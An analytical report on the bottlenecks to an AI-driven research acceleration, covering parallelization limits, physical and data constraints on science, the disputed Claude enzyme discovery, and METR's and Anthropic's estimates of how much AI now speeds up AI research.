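A laboratory also has to choose how to use each gain in efficiency. If training becomes four times as efficient, the laboratory can train an equally good model in about three weeks or a better model in three months. Companies have usually preferred the better model. A laboratory that wanted the fastest feedback might choose shorter runs, but each run would add less capability. The generation time is therefore partly a choice, and it could be shorter than today's three months.

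The earlier example with a three-month minimum assumed that AI researchers can fit a growing amount of work into the same time, which is possible only if the extra work can be done in parallel. If finding the next improvement takes a longer chain of experiments, each dependent on the one before, generations get longer no matter how many researchers and chips the laboratory has.

### How many researchers can work at once

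Doubling a factory's workers and machines at least doubles its output, because the new half can copy the old. But a second research team that discovers the same algorithm as the first adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models don't account for this enough.

The standard equation includes a parameter, λ, for duplicated effort, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers work on it, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. With a good enough simulation of the production line, they could run many of the tests at the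 same time.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project. In his model, research is limited either by this technology or by raw inputs, such as AI researchers and computing, whichever is scarcer. He thinks raw inputs have usually been scarcer, so historical data on returns to research contain little information about the limit set by parallelization technology.

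*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), crediting Trammell, suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each further task would be harder to share. In the standard equation, λ would then fall as research labour grows, and an estimate of r from today's laboratories would be too high for an automated laboratory.

Trammell distinguishes three cases.

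- If the technology for working in parallel improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but progress does not keep accelerating.

The laboratory from earlier sections illustrates the difference. Each AI system doubles its available research labour, and each generation needs 50 percent more work than the last. Suppose the laboratory can at first use twice the labour it has. The table shows how many months each generation takes if the amount of labour it can use grows at various rates.

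| Generation | Capacity doubles each generation | Grows by 60% | Grows by 50% | Grows by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 6 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 6 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6 | 22.9 |

The first three rates correspond to Trammell's cases. In the last column, capacity grows more slowly than the work, so progress slows even though the laboratory keeps adding AI researchers. The outcome depends on how fast capacity grows, not on its initial size. A laboratory that could at first use 1,000 times its current labour would accelerate for longer but end up with the same pattern.

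AI researchers have some clear advantages over people in working together. A new copy can start with everything an existing one knows, and copies can share code and records of experiments without years of training. They also won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. Human organisations often find it harder to work together as they grow. One researcher Forethought interviewed warned that more engineers can slow a project down because they all have to review one another's code.

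The copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If one overlooks an idea, the others will probably overlook it too, and a thousand research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times each. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He regards this as a severe but not permanent limitation of current systems, because developers can alter neural networks far more easily than human brains and could make AI researchers that differ.

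Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination software raises that number. The experiment would have to separate the difficulty of working in parallel from the difficulty of finding more improvements to the same model. The history of such improvements might also show how much of the work could be done in parallel, because researchers could have found independent improvements at the same time, but not those that build on one another.

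Trammell still thinks automation will probably produce an explosion, and his argument concerns only the number of researchers. Progress can speed up without more researchers if each AI system is better at choosing ideas than the last.

### Slower progress or an end to acceleration

All three limits make progress slower than the number of AI researchers would suggest. A minimum time for experiments can also end the acceleration, but growth then stays exponential. Scarce experimental computing can even make progress slow down, if each advance takes more experiments than the last and the laboratory cannot run more of them. That happens only if useful experiments still need about as much computing as algorithms improve. Limits on working in parallel can have either effect, depending on whether coordination improves as fast as research gets harder.

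Getting around one limit can also make another worse. A laboratory that replaces one large experiment with a thousand small ones may save computing and time, but its researchers must compare and combine a thousand results. If they instead run a long series of quick experiments, each based on the last, they avoid most of the duplicated work but have to wait for each result.

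## Research that depends on the physical world

An AI laboratory can test a new training method on chips it already owns. Medicine, materials science and engineering also need cells to grow, patients to volunteer and factories to make parts. AI research could therefore accelerate while these fields continued at close to their present pace. "What forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume" compares this narrow acceleration with a broad one.

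### One drug from target to approval

A new drug usually starts with a target, such as a protein that helps cause a disease. *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (Paul et al., 2010), written at the drug company Eli Lilly, estimates how long a typical drug then takes to reach the market. The last column of the table adds a rough classification of what takes up most of the time.

| Stage | Years | What mostly takes the time |
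|---|---|---|
| Find compounds that act on the target | 1.0 | Thinking, with laboratory tests |
| Turn the best of them into promising leads | 1.5 | Thinking, with laboratory tests |
| Refine the leads into one drug candidate | 2.0 | Thinking, with laboratory tests |
| Test its safety in cells and animals | 1.0 | Biology |
| Phase I trial, for safety and dose | 1.5 | Human participation and biology |
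| Phase II trial, for first signs of benefit | 2.5 | Human participation and biology |
| Phase III trial, for proof in many patients | 2.5 | Human participation and biology |
| Review by the regulator, and launch | 1.5 | Regulation |
| Total | 13.5 | |

If the first three stages took no time, the drug would still need nine years, so development would go only 1.5 times as fast. Even this overstates the gain from faster thinking in those stages, because chemists spend much of the 4.5 years making and testing compounds. But people also think during the later stages, when they design trials, analyse results and write the application for approval. If thinking takes up a quarter of the other nine years, which is only a guess, removing it too would cut the total to 6.75 years. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone could then at most double the speed of development.

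These figures leave out the search for the target. Working out what causes a disease can take decades, and better thinking might shorten that search far more than it would shorten development.

These figures also measure how long one drug takes, not how many drugs arrive each year. Paul and colleagues estimate that only about 12 percent of the compounds that enter Phase I reach the market. If AI chose compounds so well that all of them succeeded, the same number entering Phase I would yield more than eight times as many drugs. Companies would have to run many more large late-stage trials, and the first of these drugs would still take years to arrive, but after that medicine would improve much faster. The delay slows progress more when researchers need the result of one trial to know what to try next. Three nine-year trials run in sequence take 27 years, however many other trials run at the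 same time.

### How intelligence might get around the slow steps

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks how much science would gain from millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, and names five things that could hold them back. Cells, animals and machines react at their own speed. Some fields lack data, and particle physics will lack it until someone builds a larger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict. Laws and habits slow many projects down. The fifth limit is the laws of physics, which intelligence cannot change.

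Amodei accepts that these limits would hold AI back severely at first, but he expects it to find ways around most of them over time, except the laws of physics. AI might develop cell experiments to replace slower animal experiments, design instruments to collect the missing data, or find ways to make clinical trials cheaper and less necessary. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

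That is a speedup of about ten, compared with two in the drug example, mainly because Amodei is thinking about discoveries. He argues that a small number of them drive most progress in biology, and that scientists could have made many of them much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. They spent some of that time waiting for data, since they had to sequence many more genomes before the function of CRISPR became clear, but a good part of the delay was because nobody had yet thought of the idea.

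He also thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large, so a company can finish recruiting sooner. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says won approval in nine months.

The vaccine trials were also fast because the virus was spreading fast. Pfizer had recorded 170 infections less than four months after its final trial began. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia cannot show a benefit until some untreated participants develop dementia, however well the drug works. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the extreme case of medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test. Researchers could instead measure an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, but they would first have to show that it predicts the disease.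 Amodei's reply is therefore convincing for illnesses where a good drug helps within weeks, but much less so for prevention.

People may also want to keep some of the limits they have set. According to R&D World, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, has advised customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the FDA on its own.

### The evidence for hard physical steps, three years later

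*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 article in The Gradient by a journalist and an AI researcher, collects economists' reasons for doubting that AI would transform growth. It first notes that income per person in the leading economy has never grown at a trend rate above 3 percent a year. Its central example is an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, the economy might only double in size, because people still want buildings and articles are a poor substitute for them.

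Physical tasks can limit research in the same way. A scientist who has to summarise papers and pipette fluids into test tubes still has to pipette after AI takes over the summarising. The essay quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who writes that if we cannot automate everything, "we get no acceleration at all".

Clancy's conclusion is too strong if the manual share of the work shrinks fast enough, as it can in Tadepalli's model. Whether it does depends largely on which physical and technical problems stay hard. The essay's view of which ones will is based on what AI could and could not do in 2023.

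| Evidence in the essay | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Robots could not tie shoelaces | Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot tying them in 2024 |
| Developers had failed to make AI drivers despite massive effort | By April 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week |
| High-quality text for training might run out by 2026 | In 2024, the researchers behind this forecast moved the date to between 2026 and 2032 |
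| Ten times more computing for training would be impractically expensive | Training computation has kept growing four- to fivefold a year |
| Radiologists were still in demand | American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology in 2025 |

Most of the technical evidence is out of date, so it no longer supports the claim that these steps will stay hard. But progress on physical tasks was slow. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took about sixteen years to reach that many rides. The evidence about adoption has held up better. Radiologists have kept their jobs even though software can read many scans, and according to the essay, London still employed well-paid Underground drivers decades after technology could replace at least part of their work.

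### More intelligence with the same machines

*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) turned the argument into a model that economists and AI researchers could both use. It divides the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. An excavator belongs to the physical sector, and the skill of controlling it belongs to the intelligence sector. Better control wastes less fuel and movement, but beyond some point, moving more earth requires a bigger shovel or a second excavator.

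The model combines the two sectors with the same constant-elasticity formula that Forethought used for labour and computing. Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution at 0.6. The next table gives the two sectors equal weights and shows what happens if intelligence grows while physical output stays the same.

| Intelligence | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 2.64 |
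| 1,000 | 2.79 |
| Unlimited | 2.83 |

The first tenfold increase in intelligence more than doubles output, and all further increases together add only another third. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. Once intelligence is abundant, output can grow only as fast as physical capacity, which grows slowly. They cite estimates that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months, while the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. If it halves every six months, the price of an AI task would fall fivefold in about 14 months.

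Kording and Marinescu say that nobody has directly measured the elasticity between the two sectors. They took their value of 0.6 from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace labour with capital. At 0.6, unlimited intelligence would multiply output by 2.83, but at 0.9 it would multiply output by 512. Some of their other evidence is about people, such as the two future Nobel laureates who scored too low on IQ tests to join a famous study of gifted children. This is a reason to doubt that a high IQ guarantees success, but it is weak evidence about what a system far outside the human range could do.

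A bigger problem is that extra intelligence in the model never improves the physical sector. In reality, engineers use intelligence to design better excavators and build factories that make them more cheaply. They can also replace a physical step with a calculation, and Kording and Marinescu accept that this would make the two sectors easier to substitute for each other over time. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did this for one step in biology by predicting the shapes of proteins, which researchers otherwise have to work out in the laboratory.

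The model also allows for fast progress within AI research. Kording and Marinescu note that research productivity has fallen in many fields, but that patents in computers and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s. They suggest that using intelligence to improve intelligence may bring better returns than using it to change the physical world.

### Learning a job from a few months of recordings

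AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had collected over decades. Most jobs have no such dataset, and today's AI needs far more examples than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Transformer, suspects that AI will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. If he is right, AI could take over AI research and still need years to learn surgery or plant engineering.

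Tom Davidson replies that this assumes today's learning algorithms. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he argues that automated AI research would find algorithms that learn from as little data as people do, since the human brain shows such learning is possible. The same algorithm can also work in different domains. AlphaZero can learn either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for sound, images and robot control.

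With such an algorithm, a few months of recordings might be enough. If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in that job. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

In his reply, he assumes that the explosion has already happened. He concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research itself, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little recorded research judgement. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes this his main objection. Reed thinks each attempt to record research judgement would take months, the first attempts would fail, and the delays would add up to several years.

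Once the explosion is under way, Davidson expects missing data to delay each generation by about the same proportion. If each took 50 percent longer, a series of 12, 6 and 3 months would become 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress would still accelerate. This is correct as long as the proportional slowdown stays constant, but it could grow if each new technique were harder to learn without human examples than the one before. Davidson expects better learning methods to reduce this problem.

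The plan also depends on algorithms developed on digital tasks working on physical ones. Sceptics point out that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, while self-driving cars took decades because developers could not let them crash millions of times to learn from their mistakes. Davidson answers that AI companies can test whether an algorithm transfers to real tasks and keep adjusting it until it does. That seems plausible for tasks where mistakes do little harm, but an algorithm for surgery would need to be good before anyone could test it on patients.

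Four months of recordings also cannot show how slow projects turn out. In that time, a thousand drug developers would contribute over 300 years of decisions in total, but none of their new drugs would get from target to approval. AI could learn to imitate the decisions without learning which were good. Old company records would help if the companies agreed to share them.

Many companies might refuse to share their data, because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Sellers of AI for businesses now promise never to train on a customer's data. Davidson thinks AI companies could offer enough money to persuade reluctant companies, or train a separate system for each customer, but he accepts that some deals could fail because of distrust.

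### Automated laboratories and the enzyme dispute

AI has advanced fastest where it can check its results quickly. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives mathematics as an example and says that checking results in the life sciences is more complex and expensive. Robots can speed up some of this checking. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40 percent. This is a favourable case for automation because the reactions need no living cells and a machine can measure how much protein each one makes.

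In an earlier materials science experiment, the problem was interpreting the results rather than the slow physical work that people usually worry will limit AI in laboratories. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had worked quickly, but their speed was of little use because the software had misinterpreted what they made.

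Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in 2026 and announced its first discovery on September 23. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says this would have taken an expert weeks or months.

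One AI agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside an unusual enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They write that the agents' transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats as odd. Standard software would probably have missed the repeats, because it sorts sequences by features people chose in advance.

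Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had already found the same system. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays a *New York Times* report, Mestre first saw the enzymes in 2022, and the group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He says the group used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. None of this work was public, but Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude.

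Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He thinks information about his research may have reached the model through training or, more likely, that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggests. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART. Two groups can also find the same thing independently. The transcripts are evidence that Claude recognised the pattern in the DNA, but they can't establish what the model had learned beforehand or why the scientists chose this family of enzymes.

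Comparing the four years in Copenhagen with the 21 hours at Anthropic therefore overstates the speedup, because Mestre's group spent part of its four years studying the system after finding it, while the 21 hours cover only the search. Even if Anthropic's account is right, AI reduced weeks or months of searching to a day. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what ART does. If the search would have taken three months and turning ART into a useful tool took another five years, the faster search would save about 5 percent of the total time.

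The gain could be larger if the agents find things that nobody would otherwise have looked for. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that AI is good at finding something rare in a large amount of material and can quickly follow many leads that turn out to be unproductive. But someone then has to test each find. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said that robots are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off experiments that a good student does almost instinctively. Anthropic is investing in ways for AI agents to operate laboratory equipment safely.

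The dispute has also made some scientists more careful with their data. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's whole team had been sharing its research with Claude. He is now winding down the projects he ran with it and moving to other companies' models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to enter unpublished results into such tools, and Davidson's plan for teaching AI real-world jobs depends on people sharing records of their work.

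## How strong the feedback is in AI laboratories

In 2026, Anthropic became the best-documented case of AI contributing to AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's new code in May. In September, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. In October, employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

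All four figures could be right, because they measure different things.

### From 90 percent of the code to 4 percent more progress

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and used to spend 10 of them writing code. AI now writes 90 percent of the code. The researcher spends one hour writing the rest and three hours instructing the AI and checking its work, so the same work now takes 34 hours. Some of the coding tasks, which used to take four hours in total, now need only a short instruction. The AI leads only these tasks.

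The researcher works 1.18 times as fast, but algorithmic progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which the AI has not increased. If 1 percent more labour raises the pace of algorithmic progress by half a percent, algorithms improve 1.08 times as fast. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress and larger training runs for the other half, overall AI progress is 1.04 times as fast.

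| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |
| Share of research led by AI | 10% |
| Speedup of the researcher | 1.18 times |
| Speedup of overall AI progress | 1.04 times |

An AI that wrote no code but chose much better experiments could also greatly speed up progress while scoring zero on the first measure.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses this figure to estimate how much faster the research itself has become, though he stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

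Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time. Under Amdahl's law, faster coding could then at most double the pace of research, so researchers could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code doesn't fit such a strict bottleneck unless AI also speeds up the other work or much of the extra code is useless.

If the code is useful and AI speeds up only the coding, the constant-elasticity formula from "How human-only tasks cap the speedup" gives the researcher's overall speedup. If coding used to take half of the researcher's time, the speedup is 2.6 times at σ = 0.3 and 2.8 times at σ = 1, so the elasticity hardly matters here. Coding's share of the time matters more, since the speedup is only 1.5 to 1.7 times if coding used to take a quarter.

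These estimates fail if each line of code is worth less than before, which is likely. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, a very large increase in code led to only slightly more releases. Anthropic now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

### Anthropic's automation index

The amount of research that AI leads should be a better measure of progress than the number of lines of code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish this measure, along with figures on how well they oversee AI agents and how they allocate computing power.

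Anthropic built an index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate, on a scale, how far AI had automated each of 378 categories of work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

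In August 2026, 26 percent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The jump from less than 1 percent to 26 percent may exaggerate the change in how fast people work. If a task needed three prompts in February and one in August, it moved from AL3 to AL4, although the researcher may have saved only a few minutes. The index can also miss large gains. If AI working under close direction goes from doing half of a task to nine tenths of it, the task stays at AL3.

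Lists like Anthropic's partly address Newman's complaint that nobody had seriously tried to list the activities in AI research. Epoch AI has also published one, with more than sixty tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5. Epoch compiled its list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt. But neither list gives the speedup for each task, which is needed to apply Amdahl's law.

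Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the model that does the work. The same family of models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The company's interests could bias the figure in either direction. A high number makes Claude look valuable shortly before Anthropic sells shares to the public, but it could also invite regulation.

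### How fast developers work and how fast they feel

The best evidence on individual speed comes from a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had shortened their work by 20 percent.

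By contrast, technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Much of the difference from the trial is probably real, because AI agents can now complete far longer tasks than in early 2025. But the survey figures are self-reported, and in the trial, which timed the work, developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents were wrong by the same factor, they would actually be 0.9 to 1.3 times as productive with AI. Different people using different tools may not make the same mistake, so this calculation only illustrates how uncertain the survey results are.

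The same doubt applies to a much-debated figure from Anthropic. Its staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from using Claude Mythos Preview, according to the system card, the technical document published with the model in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) had already called an earlier staff survey weak evidence in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and doubts about how well employees can judge such gains.

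Employees have since reported even larger gains. Their average in October was 12 for Anthropic's most capable internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these polls very weak evidence too, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person speeds up the whole company by less.

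The trend may still be informative. If employees exaggerated their productivity gain by the same factor in both polls, the true gain doubled between them.

### The three factors in the economists' estimate

None of these figures shows whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues try to determine this by estimating the strength of the links in the loop. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three factors exceeds 1.

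| Factor | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1 | Efficiency roughly triples each year, and so do laboratory staff and the supply of chips |
| Extra research input from one more ECI point | Unknown | Mostly surveys of AI users |
| ECI points gained from 1 percent more efficiency | 0.065 | Epoch AI's data on training computation and ECI scores |

When r is 1, a 1 percent gain in efficiency must increase research input by at least 1 percent for acceleration to continue. That efficiency gain raises the ECI by 0.065 points, so a one-point gain in the ECI must increase research input by about 15 percent. Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a one-point gain, had made research 15 percent more productive.

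Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the unknown factor. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If productivity rose fourfold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, as the Mythos Preview survey suggests, each point added about 9 percent. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

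On this estimate, the feedback was a little over half as strong as it would need to be for acceleration to sustain itself. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the link between AI capability and the rate of algorithmic progress.

### How far the 15 and the 9 percent could move

The threshold depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues take the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study of pretraining, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process of developing a model. But research input may also be growing much faster than threefold now, because laboratories run so many AI agents. The table shows the threshold in each case, using tenfold growth in research input only as an example.

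| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research input | r | Extra research input needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 0.5 | 32% |

In the second row, the estimate of 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli's r of 1.07 would hardly change the original threshold.

The last factor may be too high. It is based on the assumption that more efficient algorithms raise the ECI as much as an equivalent increase in training computation would. But if many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would gain less from them.

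The 9 percent figure is probably also too high, even if employees judged their own productivity correctly. Research also needs computing power, so making every person four times as productive doesn't quadruple research input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If each 1 percent increase in labour therefore raises research input by about a third of a percent, a fourfold increase in labour raises it by only 59 percent, or about 3 percent per ECI point.

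Spending data can be used to check this without relying on researchers' own estimates of their productivity. If a laboratory divides its research budget well, the share it spends on running AI researchers equals the proportional effect of their labour on research input. For example, if that share is one half, 1 percent more AI research labour raises research input by 0.5 percent. One more ECI point has the same effect as giving those AI researchers 16 to 35 percent more computation, so the laboratory would have to spend between about half and all of its research budget on running them to reach the 15 percent threshold.

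No laboratory has published this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, AI labour accounted for at most 1 percent of OpenAI's research computing at the start of 2026, though its share may no longer be small.

This growth is one reason Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. They also expect each gain in capability to add more to research than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-1 and GPT-2 were too weak to do useful research. Some evidence suggests that the models' judgement is improving too. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude, Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 percent of the time in April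 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025.

The loop could also weaken again if agents quickly find most of the improvements available in the algorithms they work on. An average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest point, and the polls suggest that the gain may have become larger. If productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newer internal model, and the newer model scored at most about five points higher, productivity rose by at least 15 percent per point. But the adjustment for computing would then raise the threshold again, because labour is only part of research input.

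### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Before METR published its assessment, outsiders had to judge the pace of progress mostly from released models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He warned that an apparent jump on agentic tasks was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training computation.

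METR examined this possibility by reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. Infobae reports that METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks is about twofold, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

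The finding surprised some forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The forecasters were surprised partly because METR's figure includes newer internal models that the public had not seen. Those models also make the figure higher than the speedup of 1.7 times estimated in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

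If growth in training computation stayed the same, algorithmic progress must have accelerated more than the index of overall AI progress, to make up for computation not accelerating. Suppose Anthropic's training computation grows 4.5 times a year and its algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in computation, efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold a year. It would double every two and a half months instead of every seven and a half. These growth rates are industry-wide, not Anthropic's own, so the exact number means little.

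METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it calls this number very uncertain. If the pace rose to about 1.9 or 2 times its earlier level, AI alone would have raised it to 1.7 or 1.8 times. This is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion in September that it had seen no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks the new findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether AI's contribution is just below or just above a factor of two.

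The speedup is also far below the 12-fold speedup that employees reported for themselves. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the employees' figure is for one recent model and the other covers a whole year. Still, both could be correct. Under Amdahl's law, making 45 percent of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged makes the whole 1.7 times faster.

People still direct the work. Researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make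 the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The pace of research can therefore double while human bottlenecks remain. The doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because outside inputs were growing too. Progress could settle at the new pace if the extra research input came from a one-time surge in the use of agents. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform in August. It can't keep multiplying that number without more chips or more efficient models.

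METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it says it has no confidence in this conclusion, and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. It also warns that the index could overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

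Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

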